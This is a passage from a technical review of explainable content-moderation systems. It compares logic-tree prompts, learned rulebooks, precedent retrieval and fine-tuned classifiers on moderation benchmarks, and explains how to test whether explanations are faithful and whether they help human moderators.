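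The tree worked well with only half of the models. The paper's summary gives a recall of 0.82 to 0.89, which leaves out the other models' recall of 0.50 and 0.14. Joining conditions with AND makes misses likely. If a model correctly answers "yes" to each of three required conditions 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. A model that answers "yes" too rarely can therefore miss nearly all the texts that meet every condition.

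The test also favours the tree in two ways. Leaving out the posts on which the laypeople disagreed removes many hard cases. And the dataset's "punishable" label comes from annotators' answers about 15 elements of the offence, so the correct answers themselves came from a logic tree. On 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, GPT-4o's precision with the tree fell to 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the long prompt. With the tree, it found eight of the nine punishable posts, a recall of 0.89, but with so few posts the true rate could easily be 60% or 95%.

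A legal researcher with no special knowledge of this offence took about three hours to write the tree. Refining it on about 50 other posts took another four to five hours. That is a modest effort for one provision, but a platform with 40 policies would need about 300 hours at this rate. When a court changes the meaning of one element, the author only has to update the summary attached to that element's question.

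### A rulebook learned from mistakes

Language models can also write the rules. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, automate the cycle that a human rule writer goes through when reading false alarms and misses. Each rule in their rulebook consists of a label, a situation in which the rule applies, exceptions and an example. The procedure starts with no rules and repeats these steps six times:

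1. Apply the current rules to a batch of 30 labelled texts.
2. Where a rule fired wrongly, one language model proposes exceptions and another rewrites the rule.
3. Where no rule fired but one should have, the models describe what was missed and write a new rule.
4. Add the results to a pool of candidates, and choose the best set of at most eight rules from the whole pool.

The last step uses stored answers, because having a model test every set of rules would be far too slow. With 50 candidates, there are about 655 million sets of eight or fewer. The system applies each rule to a text separately and combines the results by a fixed order of priority among the labels. It can therefore store every rule's answer for each of 400 validation texts, which takes 50 × 400 = 20,000 requests, and compute the result for any set from those answers. Because there is a small penalty for each rule, an additional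 rule is worth including only if it raises the F1 score, averaged over the classes, by at least 0.0025.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on long documents, none of them from content moderation. One task is to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient will soon return to the hospital. One learned rule, which a doctor could read and dispute, predicts a return when a cancer patient goes home while the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment, except when the patient is stable and has not started treatment.

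The scores below are average F1 over the classes:

| Method | Contracts | Peer reviews | Hospital returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| Learned rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned classifier | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |
| Small model trained with the rulebook's help | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

The rulebook did better than the direct prompt but not the ordinary classifier. It needed only 580 labelled texts, while the classifier used more than 7,000 for each task. The rulebook needs a capable model to apply it: with a 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse than a direct prompt on two of the three tasks.

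The best system, in the last row, gives up much of the traceability. A large language model reads the rulebook and writes reasons for the training labels, and a small model learns to produce such reasons itself, then is improved with reinforcement learning. The small model does not see the rulebook when it classifies a new text. It also does not learn to cite rules, because the large model's prompt forbids naming them in the reasons. Zhou and colleagues argue that the small model has learned the rules and still follows them. Even so, a platform that wants to trace each flag to a specific rule should use the rulebook directly and accept the lower score.

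With two classes, a text gets the non-default label if any rule fires, so one bad rule can cause false alarms regardless of the other seven. A person can delete a rule that causes too many false alarms without changing the others in the rulebook. In Rulemapping, by contrast, one wrong "no" can cause a violation to be missed.

### Picking a rule from the whole policy

Most communities have only a list of rules, not a logic tree. PluRule uses pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion to test whether a model can apply such a list. One comment in each pair breaks a rule of its community, and the other counts as compliant. The model must name the rule that the first comment breaks and answer "no rules broken" for the second.

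*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports a best exact-match accuracy of 57.7% for GPT-5.2, compared with 50% for always answering "no rules broken". This small gap slightly understates GPT-5.2's usefulness, because always giving that answer catches no violations. When it saw only the comment, GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 40.9% of violations and cleared 69.2% of compliant comments, for an accuracy of 55.0%. A tool that fails to name the right rule for most violations and wrongly flags almost a third of compliant comments cannot moderate without a human.

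GPT-5.2's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of rule. Given the whole discussion and any images, it reached 69% on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion. It got 44% on reposts and 30% on rules about locations, which is worse than never flagging anything. A comment usually shows whether its author is rude, but recognizing a repost requires posts that the model hasn't seen.

### Written rules against precedents

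Mazzoni and Failla also tested whether earlier decisions help a model apply rules. They used two "System One" models, Jev and Laya, which read instructions and examples as a language model does but return a choice from a list, or a probability, instead of generated text. In one condition, the model received all the rules. In another, it also received the five most similar earlier posts and the decisions on them. The possible answers stayed the same, so any difference comes from these precedents.

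Besides PluRule, they used HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent.

| Test | Model | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six large communities | Jev | 52.7 | 65.1 |
| PluRule, test set | Jev | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| HateModerate | Jev | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| PluRule, six large communities | Laya | 38.1 | 36.7 |
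| PluRule, test set | Laya | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| HateModerate | Laya | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points, all far more than chance would explain. Laya lost 1.4 points in the six large communities and gained 1.4 on the PluRule test set. It gained about nine points on HateModerate, but with the rules alone it had flagged every sentence there. Precedents help some models a lot, but a platform has to test whether they help its own model.

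The HateModerate scores also show that written rules can work poorly by themselves. About 41% of the sentences break no rule, so a program that never flagged anything would have beaten Jev's 29.4%. With only the rules, Jev wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless sentences.

Scores are easy to misread when a model is given precedents without the rules. Its options were then limited to the rules broken in the five retrieved cases and "no rules broken". Jev's accuracy on the PluRule test set rose to 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's best, but it predicted the right rule for only 26.5% of violations, compared with 43.9% when it had both the rules and the precedents. The right rule was often missing from the options, so Jev predicted "no rules broken" more often, which raised its accuracy because half the test comments are compliant.

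On HateModerate, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the policies' names in the precedents with arbitrary codes and left out the descriptions. A precedent might then show that an earlier sentence broke "policy 17", without any sign of what policy 17 prohibits. Jev did slightly better with the codes (52.5%) than with the real names (50.9%). With both the real names and the descriptions, it scored 50.8%.

With the codes, Jev can only have matched the new sentence to similar ones and copied their code. If a platform then sent the author the text of policy 17, the author would read a rule that played no part in the decision. The similar sentences would be the faithful explanation, as with the nearest-neighbour classifiers described earlier.

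The written rules did help Jev name the right policy. With all 41 descriptions and the precedents, it did so for 54.3% of violations, compared with 40.7% with the codes, probably because it could also choose policies that none of the retrieved cases violated. But it also flagged about half of the harmless sentences, up from 30%.

### Which rules do the models cite?

ModerationBench compares instructions and examples on 4,000 posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did their own labelling of the posts and gave several models either Bluesky's policy or earlier moderation decisions. Their assembled version of the policy has 177 rules in about 3,000 words. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed part of the policy comes from the vendor of its automated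 system.

On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples typical of each kind of violation. This difference is not meaningful, since only about 25 of the posts were unsafe. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it missed almost nine in ten unsafe posts. Examples made Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 about three times as expensive, mostly because the models had to process the example images for every post.

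When the models received only the names and short descriptions of the labels, they flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed instructions, which include exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Majumdar and colleagues then asked the models to cite excerpts from the policy to justify their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. This isn't necessarily a fault, since half of the rules state general principles and some may not apply to any of the 1,000 posts. A list of the uncited rules is still useful to policy writers, because each rule on it is either irrelevant to these posts or overlooked by the models.

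The two models cited the rules with more similar frequency when they chose the same label. The rank correlation was 0.82 (1 would mean that both rank the rules in the same order), compared with 0.58 when they chose different labels. For example, Gemma labelled a post that insults Christ in crude sexual terms "intolerance" and cited its attack on Christian beliefs, while Qwen labelled it "rude" and cited the crude language, so the reason given to the post's author would have depended on which model the platform used.

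This pattern shows that the citations match the decisions, but it is weak evidence that the citations explain them. A model would produce the same pattern if it chose a label on some unrelated basis and then cited a passage that fit.

Two of the researchers judged the cases where Gemma and Qwen disagreed, and they agreed only weakly on which citation was better (kappa 0.25) and which decision was better (0.27). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators had reached 0.813 when labelling the benchmark, but the later cases were harder by design, since the models had already disagreed on them, and the judges could also answer "both" or "neither". Still, these are the posts whose authors are most likely to appeal, and there may be no single right rule to cite for them.

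### Why nearest precedents helped in one study and hurt in the other

Majumdar and colleagues also gave the models the earlier violations most similar to each post. The models did much worse than with typical examples because they flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". But Mazzoni and Failla found that similar precedents helped Jev on a version of the same benchmark.

| | Mazzoni and Failla | Majumdar and colleagues |
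|---|---|---|
| Precedents for each post | the five nearest, safe or unsafe | the ten nearest violations for each label, plus ten safe posts from a separate collection |
| Source of the decisions | the benchmark's annotators | Bluesky's moderation service |
| Unsafe share of the tested posts | 30% | 2.7% |
| Images | described in words | shown to the model |
| Result | Jev's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79 | more false alarms than with typical examples |

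The choice of precedents is the most likely cause. Suppose someone posts "I hate how often women get interrupted in meetings". The five nearest posts of any kind would probably include similar complaints that moderators allowed. But if the forum retrieves only the nearest violations, the prompt will contain dozens of the removed posts most similar to this one. The safe examples came from verified accounts of news media, universities and other organisations and look nothing like it, so almost everything in the prompt suggests that such posts get removed.

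ModerationBench includes the 1,000 unmoderated posts that most resembled moderated ones, and annotators judged about 65% of these to be safe. Close resemblance to a violation is therefore poor evidence that a post breaks the rules, unless the model is also given similar safe posts. Class-RAG, described earlier, retrieves the nearest safe and violating examples for each text.

The other differences could also contribute. According to the annotators, about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated were safe, so some of the precedents were probably wrong. False alarms also lower F1 more when only 2.7% of posts are unsafe. The models also differ, and the same precedents can help one model and hurt another. When the models had to tell offensive tweets from harmless ones, similar precedents lowered Laya's AUC from 0.800 to 0.702 but raised Jev's from 0.789 to 0.816. Neither study changed only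 the mix of safe and unsafe precedents, though that experiment would be easy.

### Choosing a design

A trained classifier with keyword rules is still the better choice for a platform with many posts, a stable policy and thousands of labels. Fine-tuned classifiers usually scored higher than the checklist and the learned rulebook on text like their training data, and they are much cheaper to run. Applying the full Bluesky policy with Gemini 3.5 cost about a cent per post, or roughly $12,000 a day for a million posts. The keyword rules can handle anything literal, such as banned links.

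Narrow questions are worth the effort when a decision has serious consequences and depends on a few conditions that people can write down, as in a criminal statute. They suit a platform that must show which condition a post met and let the author dispute it. Someone has to spend about a day on each rule, test several language models, and read a sample of the individual answers as well as the final labels. If the conditions are unclear but a few hundred labelled texts exist, a learned rulebook can provide a first draft for a person to edit.

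Giving a model the whole policy makes sense when there are many rules, they change often, and a moderator reads the result before anyone acts on it. A small community can use a new rule the day it adopts it. The prompt should include the exceptions, and the community should test whether adding similar precedents, including safe ones, improves the results. A model's confidence can help decide which posts need a moderator, but only after testing. Jev was at least 80% confident on 72% of the ModerationBench posts and correct on 94% of those. On the PluRule test set, with the rules and precedents, it was that confident on 41% of comments and correct on only 68% of those.

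A large platform can run the classifier, which needs little compute, on every post and have a language model answer narrow questions about only the flagged posts. If the classifier flags 1% of a million posts, the Mistral model would need about three and a half hours on one graphics card to answer ten questions about each of those 10,000 posts. The platform should remove a post only if the answers also support removal. Otherwise the classifier alone makes the decision, and the answers are just another post hoc explanation.

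## Testing whether the explanation reflects the decision

A person judging a finished system can test its explanations by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the decision changes. If a forum tells an author that the words "hate" and "women" led to a flag, deleting those words should matter more than deleting others. The test needs a random sample of flagged texts and the ability to run the classifier on edited copies:

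1. For each flagged text, record the score, the rules that fired and the exemplars in the explanation.
2. Measure coverage, the share of flags for which a rule fires or a close exemplar exists.
3. Delete the words that made the rule fire and count how many flags disappear. Do the same on fresh copies with as many random words.
4. Replace the cited exemplars with those of another rule.
5. Remove the rule.
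6. Break the results down by rule.

The tester should measure coverage first because it limits the other tests. If at least one rule fires on 140 of 200 flagged posts, the rules cover 70% of the flags. If 30 of the other 60 posts have an exemplar above the similarity cut-off, total coverage is 170/200, or 85%. High coverage is easy to get, since a rule that fired on the word "the" would cover nearly every flag. The tester should therefore run the rules on posts that the classifier did not flag. If the rules fire on 60% of those too, 70% coverage is very little evidence that they reflect the classifier's decisions.

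### Deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark for explanations that consist of words from the text, and defined two scores that researchers still use. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the words in the explanation:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

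High comprehensiveness means the classifier becomes much less confident without the words. Low sufficiency means the words alone are almost enough for the prediction. Either score is negative if the classifier becomes more confident after the change. Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on six measures, including these two.

A platform acts on decisions and not on probabilities, so a third measure is useful:

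decision-flip rate = (texts whose label changes after the deletion) / (texts tested)

Suppose the forum flags any post with a probability of at least 0.5. For the post "I hate working with women, they ruin every team", the classifier might give these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "flag" |
|---|---|
| Whole post | 0.91 |
| Without "hate" and "women" | 0.35 |
| Only "hate women" | 0.84 |
| Without two random other words (average of ten draws) | 0.86 |

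Comprehensiveness is 0.91 − 0.35 = 0.56, and sufficiency is 0.91 − 0.84 = 0.07. Deleting the two trigger words reverses the decision, so the flip rate for this one text is 100%. If one of the ten random draws also reverses it, the random flip rate is 10%. Random deletion lowers the probability by only 0.05 on average, so the trigger words matter more than most.

The post's nine words form only 36 pairs, so the tester could try them all and see where "hate" and "women" rank. For longer texts, a computer can search for the most influential set of words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) found that trying random sets, typically using up to 1,000 runs of the model, often works well. This random search beat LIME, a popular method for scoring individual words, on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

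The comparison with random words is essential because the scores depend heavily on the task. When DeYoung and colleagues ranked words at random, the average sufficiency was 0.005 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and 0.487 for e-SNLI's sentence pairs. On e-SNLI, attention weights scored 0.583, worse than random.

Their results also include an explanation that looks right but scores poorly on comprehensiveness. On articles about medical trials, the words with the highest attention weights agreed fairly well with the words people had marked as evidence (0.506, compared with 0.014 for random words). But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than the −0.001 for random words. The classifier was poor, with an F1 of 0.429, so the words that people consider evidence may not have affected its predictions.

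Papers differ on whether a higher sufficiency score is better or worse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* awards a point whenever the words alone produce the original label, so a higher score is better. Testers should check the formula before comparing a system with published figures.

### An audit of 200 flags

Suppose the tester samples 200 flagged posts, and a rule fires on 140 of them. Deleting the words that triggered the rule reverses 63 decisions, and deleting the same number of random words instead reverses 14.

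- Coverage is 140/200 = 70%.
- The flip rate is 63/140 = 45% for trigger words and 14/140 = 10% for random words.
- The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 45.

The tester can conclude that the trigger words affect the classifier's decisions far more than random words do. Deleting the trigger words removes 63 flags, or 31.5% of the whole sample. Another 77 flags survive the deletion even though a rule fires, and the remaining 60 texts had no trigger words to delete. A rule therefore fires for 70% of the flags, but the test does not show that the rules explain that many.

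Even for the 63, the test shows only that the words mattered, not that the rule did. A network that has never received the rule may have learned to react to "women". The test would therefore support the explanation "we flagged this post because it contains these words" well, but "we flagged this post because it matched our rule on contempt for women" would need more evidence.

Many of the randomly deleted words will be words like "the" and "with", whose loss hardly changes a post. A stricter comparison deletes only random nouns, verbs and adjectives. If that reversed 42 decisions instead of 14, the difference would shrink to 15 points.

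An average can also hide large differences between rules. Perhaps 80 of the 140 posts matched rules for specific slurs, and deleting the slur reversed 60 of those decisions. The other 60 posts matched rules like the one about "hate" and "women", and deleting the matched words reversed only three. The combined flip rate is 45%, but the rates for the two groups are 75% and 5%, so the platform should not present the second group of rules as reasons.

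### Swapping exemplars and removing rules

The same intervention can be informative for one design and pointless for another, depending on what enters the computation:

| Design | Deleting the trigger words | Swapping the exemplars | Removing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | reverses the flag unless another rule fires | has no effect | reverses the flag unless another rule fires |
| ImplyLoss | changes the classifier's probability and the rule's vote together | has no effect after training | shows how much the vote mattered |
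| Rule By Example | changes the post and often the exemplars used for the score | shows whether those particular exemplars mattered | leads to a comparison with other exemplars |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | shows whether the encoder relies on the words | has no effect if the new texts have the same labels | has no effect if the rule is only a note on the stored texts |
| Ordinary classifier with a post hoc explanation | shows whether the network relies on the words | has no effect | has no effect |
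| Language model with rules and precedents in its prompt | shows whether the model relies on the words | shows whether the precedents mattered | shows whether the written rule mattered |

When the table lists no effect for an item and a test finds none, the result is expected, but it confirms that the item played no part in the decision. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the tester should delete the neighbours instead of swapping them, so that the classifier takes its vote from the next-nearest texts.

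Rule By Example needs two versions of the deletion test, one that selects the exemplar again after the deletion and one that keeps the original, because deleting words can change which exemplar a post is compared with. Clarke and colleagues compare a post with the exemplars of the rules that fire, or with random ones if none does. Suppose the post about working with women scores 0.81 against the exemplar of the women rule, and the forum flags posts that score at least 0.5. Without "hate" and "women", the rule no longer fires. The system might then draw the exemplar about immigrants and give the edited post a score of 0.25, which reverses the flag. If the edited post still scores 0.6 against the original exemplar, the change of exemplar caused the reversal, because deleting the words lowered the score too little to reverse the flag.

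The swap leaves the post alone and changes the exemplar instead. If the unedited post scores only 0.31 against the exemplar about immigrants, the original exemplar was necessary for the flag. If it still scores 0.75, the system would have flagged the post whichever exemplar it used, and the displayed one explains very little. This could easily happen, because training pulls many hateful posts towards random exemplars. The tester should also swap in a different exemplar of the same rule, if there is one. If that reverses the flag too, the decision depends on the wording of a single exemplar rather than on what the rule's exemplars have in common.

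A network keeps what it learned from a rule during training, even after the rule is removed from the finished system. To measure the rule's effect on training, a developer would have to retrain without the rule and its exemplar, then compare the result with a second training run that includes both, since two runs on identical data also differ. Similarly, a language model keeps everything it learned about hate speech elsewhere when the platform's rule is removed from its prompt. If the model still flags nearly all the same posts, the rule was probably not the reason for its decisions, however well the rule fits them.

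### Do the neighbours depend on the trained network?

Hanawa and colleagues propose three minimal tests for similarity measures used to select training texts as explanations. A measure that fails any of the tests is unsuitable, but one that passes all three may still be unfaithful.

The randomisation test is the one that concerns faithfulness. It ranks all the training texts by similarity to a given text, once with the trained network and once with a copy whose weights are random. A random network has learned nothing, so the two rankings should be unrelated. The test compares them with Spearman's rank correlation, which for n texts without ties is

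ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose the trained network ranks four exemplars 1, 2, 3, 4 and the random one ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Every rank differs by one, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (4 × 15) = 0.6. If the correlation remained that high with hundreds of exemplars, the similarity would depend mostly on the texts and only partly on what the network had learned.

As described earlier, the identical class test checks whether the most similar training text has the predicted label. The identical subclass test checks whether that training text comes from the same original class as the input text after the researchers have merged the classes. Hanawa and colleagues designed both tests to measure plausibility, because an explanation such as "this is spam because it resembles this ordinary message" would not convince anyone.

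They ran the tests on two image, two text and two table datasets. Seven of the 14 measures passed the randomisation test, including all five that use gradients. The table gives results for six of the 14:

| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 87% | 74% |
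| Dot product, last layer | failed | 58% | 28% |
| Influence functions | passed | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75% |

Only the cosine of gradients did well on all three. The cosine over all layers shows why plausibility is not enough, since it found the right subclass more often than the last layer did but failed the randomisation test. Influence functions depended on the trained network but usually chose an example of the wrong class.

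A comparison with random weights is easy for a modern text classifier to pass, because even a general-purpose encoder would differ from them. A more demanding test compares the rankings before and after the encoder is trained on the platform's own data. If they hardly differ, any encoder would produce much the same neighbours. A poor result on the subclass test may be due to the network rather than the similarity measure, because, as Hanawa and colleagues point out, every explanation would fail the test if the classifier ignored the subclasses.

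### Rule systems and neural models

*Explainability in Hate Speech Detection* (Reichel, 2022), a thesis at TU Wien, compared hand-made rules with three neural models on HateXplain. One ruleset covered posts that attack women and the other posts that attack gay people. The rules match words and the grammatical relations between them, and the matched words serve as the explanation. The neural models were BERT and two older types of network, and their explanations were always five words long.

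The figures below use the label that most annotators chose. The last three columns cover only the offensive posts that each system detected. Agreement is the F1 score for matching the words that annotators marked.

| Target | System | Detection F1 | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Rules | 0.350 | 0.493 | 1.000 | 0.194 |
| Women | BERT | 0.590 | 0.466 | 0.752 | 0.204 |
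| Women | BiRNN | 0.546 | 0.342 | 0.572 | −0.093 |
| Women | CNN-GRU | 0.497 | 0.264 | 0.682 | −0.088 |
| Gay people | Rules | 0.700 | 0.563 | 0.982 | 0.036 |
| Gay people | BERT | 0.831 | 0.553 | 0.866 | 0.043 |
| Gay people | BiRNN | 0.778 | 0.354 | 0.632 | −0.051 |
| Gay people | CNN-GRU | 0.796 | 0.328 | 0.775 | −0.025 |

The rules' comprehensiveness is almost perfect by construction. A rule system gives a post a probability of 1 if a rule matches and 0 if none does, so deleting the matched words lowers the probability from 1 to 0. The same deletion might lower a neural model's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, which also reverses the decision but gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.7. Comparing how often deletion reverses the decision would have been fairer to the neural models.

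Sufficiency is lower because the rules depend on grammar. One rule fires when "woman" is the subject of a statement with "can" and "not". When Reichel's program cut a post down to the matched words, the grammar parser no longer found that relation, so the rule did not fire. This happened with about seven of the 36 posts about women that the rules had caught.

The rules explained their decisions on those 36 posts very well, but they missed the rest of the 147 posts that attacked women. If the missed posts count as zero, the rules' comprehensiveness falls from 1.000 to 0.245, equal to their recall, and all three neural models score higher, from 0.292 to 0.493. For posts attacking gay people, BERT scores highest at 0.789, compared with 0.599 for the rules.

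Measured agreement with annotators depends on how one counts partial matches. Reichel also used a stricter measure that divides the number of words the two sets share by the number that appear in either set, and gives no credit below 0.5. If annotators marked two words and a model returned those two plus three others, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4, which counts as zero, while the ordinary F1 would be 0.57. On this stricter measure, the rules scored 0.487 for women and BERT scored 0.231. Much of that lead probably comes from the rules returning one or two words while BERT had to return five.

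Reichel also found that rules that classify well do not necessarily highlight the words annotators would choose, so a rule writer who wants both accuracy and agreement with annotators has to check each separately.

### Does deletion only test broken text?

Nobody would post the sentence "I working with, they ruin every team." The classifier was probably never trained on anything like it, so its output may depend on accidents of training. Hase and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that learns to classify single words as positive or negative and is then tested with the word replaced by a blank marker. The training data never contained the marker, so the network's output for it cannot come from that data, and the score partly reflects the network's random starting weights.

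The deletion method makes a considerable difference. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing words with the marker that BERT-type models use for hidden words, or excluding them from the network's attention, reduced accuracy the least. Cutting words out reduced it by up to 4.7 points more, and setting their embeddings to zero reduced it by up to 10.5 points more.

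They also trained classifiers on a mixture of whole texts and copies with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average and made the classifiers much less sensitive to deletion. Explanation scores also changed a lot. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Much of the original score apparently arose because the shortened texts were unlike the classifier's training data. A developer can train this way from the start, but retraining a finished system in order to judge it would produce a different system.

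*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of the two scores as a remedy, which randomly blank out parts of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's importance instead of deleting whole words. This helps little with keyword rules, because they don't assign degrees of importance. A trigger word would count as fully important, so the soft version would set its whole embedding to zero. Zeroing embeddings was one of the methods that did badly in the experiment by Hase and colleagues.

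For a finished system, the best protection is to compare the result with that of deleting random words, which damages the text to a similar degree. The tester can also replace words instead of deleting them, as in "I hate working with spreadsheets, they ruin every team". This is a natural sentence, so if the classifier no longer flags it, broken grammar cannot be the cause. Writing such replacements for 140 posts would take a few hours.

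Deletion scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports raising the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.2. Unmanipulated explanations from LIME scored only 0.16 on the same task. A platform should therefore not rely on scores that a vendor supplies. Comparison with random deletions would expose a classifier that loses confidence whenever text is damaged, because its confidence would fall after those deletions too.

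### When several reasons are each enough

The post "I hate working with women, and immigrants ruin every town" triggers both the rule about women and the rule about immigrants. Suppose the classifier gives it a probability of 0.97. Deleting "hate" and "women" lowers the probability to 0.90, while deleting "immigrants" and "ruin" instead lowers it to 0.88. Neither deletion reverses the flag, and the comprehensiveness of the two rules is only 0.07 and 0.09. Deleting all four words lowers the probability to 0.20, so the two rules together matter a great deal, which a tester could miss by deleting the words for only one rule at a time.

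The tester should therefore delete the triggers of every fired rule together, and then those of each rule separately. In the audit, this might reverse another 25 of the 77 flags that survived the first deletion. The random comparison must also delete this larger number of words. If the combined deletion reverses a flag and the separate ones don't, the explanation should list both rules.

Sufficiency helps find these cases but cannot settle them. According to *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), when the cited words alone are enough for the prediction but the prediction stays the same without them, the model could have reached the label from other cues. This happens when a post contains two good reasons for the label, or when the explanation summarises the offence but the classifier did not need that summary. In the post about working with women, for instance, "they ruin every team" might be enough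 for a flag even though no rule mentions it.

### Which score to believe

An explanation can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose deleting "ruin every team" from the post about working with women lowers the probability only from 0.91 to 0.85, but keeping only those three words gives a probability of 0.90. Their sufficiency is 0.01, better than the 0.07 for "hate" and "women", but their comprehensiveness is 0.06, far worse than 0.56. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which the explanations that did best on a decision-flip measure could have the worst sufficiency.

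In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common scores, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the scores test different claims, so the tester should first decide what the explanation is meant to show. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the words the explanation selects, and sufficiency tests whether those words support the prediction by themselves. Infidelity applies only to explanations that give each word a number, and measures how well those numbers predict changes in the classifier's output when the input changes.

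Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people whose loan applications they reject. The notice must give the "principal reasons" for the rejection, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Official guidance allows a lender to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, and either set is acceptable.

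For moderation, the flip rate is usually the best measure, because an author who is told that certain words led to a removal will expect a version without them to stay up. Sufficiency is more relevant when a platform claims that a phrase breaks the rules wherever it appears. Testers should choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to report whichever score looks best.

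### Faithful explanations of bad rules

Suppose the classifier gives "I'm so glad my gay son feels welcome here" a probability of 0.80, which falls to 0.15 when the word "gay" is deleted. An explanation that cites a rule about "so" and "gay" would do well on the deletion test, with a comprehensiveness of about 0.65 if also deleting "so" changes little. It would also show that the classifier flagged the post for a terrible reason.

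The test is meant to find faults like this, though some people may see them as failures of the explanation. Hase and colleagues warn that a good explanation reflects what a model has learned, even if that is a poor basis for decisions. The tester should therefore have moderators judge separately whether each flag was right and whether the rule was an acceptable reason for it. If they reject 12 of the 63 flags that depended on trigger words, the rule writer knows which words to look at. The developer can then narrow those rules, retrain the classifier with harmless posts that contain the same words, and repeat the test.

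## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can report exactly how a classifier reached its decision and still be no help to the moderator who reads it. Tests without people, such as deleting words, can't show this. A platform has to give the explanations to readers and measure what changes:

- **speed**, in seconds per post
- **accuracy**, the share of posts that people judge correctly
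- **error detection**, the share of the classifier's wrong flags that people overturn
- **ability to predict the model**, or how often people guess what the classifier will decide
- **preference**, the display that people say they want.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags are right. Without explanations, moderators confirm 90% of the right flags and overturn 60% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. With an explanation that makes every flag look more convincing, they might confirm 96% of the right flags but overturn only 30% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 89.4%, and moderators probably work faster and like the display, but the number of harmless posts that stay down rises from four to seven per 100 flags.

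People can predict a classifier well without making better decisions. A moderator who has noticed that the classifier flags every post with the word "gay" can predict it very well, but this improves the moderator's decisions only if they also overrule the classifier.

### The Snapchat study

The best evidence on professional moderators comes from Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They asked 25 moderators at Snapchat, none of them new hires, to judge 2,400 posts each, 800 in each of three displays:

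1. The post alone.
2. The post with the text of the policy rule it was supposed to violate.
3. The post with words marked to show which part of the policy they met. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" the dehumanising comparison.

The order of the displays varied between moderators, and each set of 800 posts appeared in each display about a third of the time. The explanations came from human annotators because the best system for producing the marks had an F1 of only about 0.53. Calabrese and colleagues included errors to imitate a fallible classifier. In each display, 10% of the posts were harmless, with invented explanations where the display had any, and another 10% were violations with a wrong explanation. They edited these errors by hand so they would not be obvious, and told the moderators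 to judge the post, not the explanation.

| | Rule text | Marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post, compared with the post alone | +0.02 s (p = .94) | −1.34 s (p < .001) |
| Moderators who got faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who got slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanation consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |
| Preferred this display | 8% | 84% |

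Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post, so marking the words saved 7.4% of their time, which would be about 370 hours per million posts. The effect varied a lot between moderators, and about half showed no significant change with either kind of explanation. All three who got slower with the marks had seen that display first. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually review, so some of them probably needed time to adjust regardless of the display.

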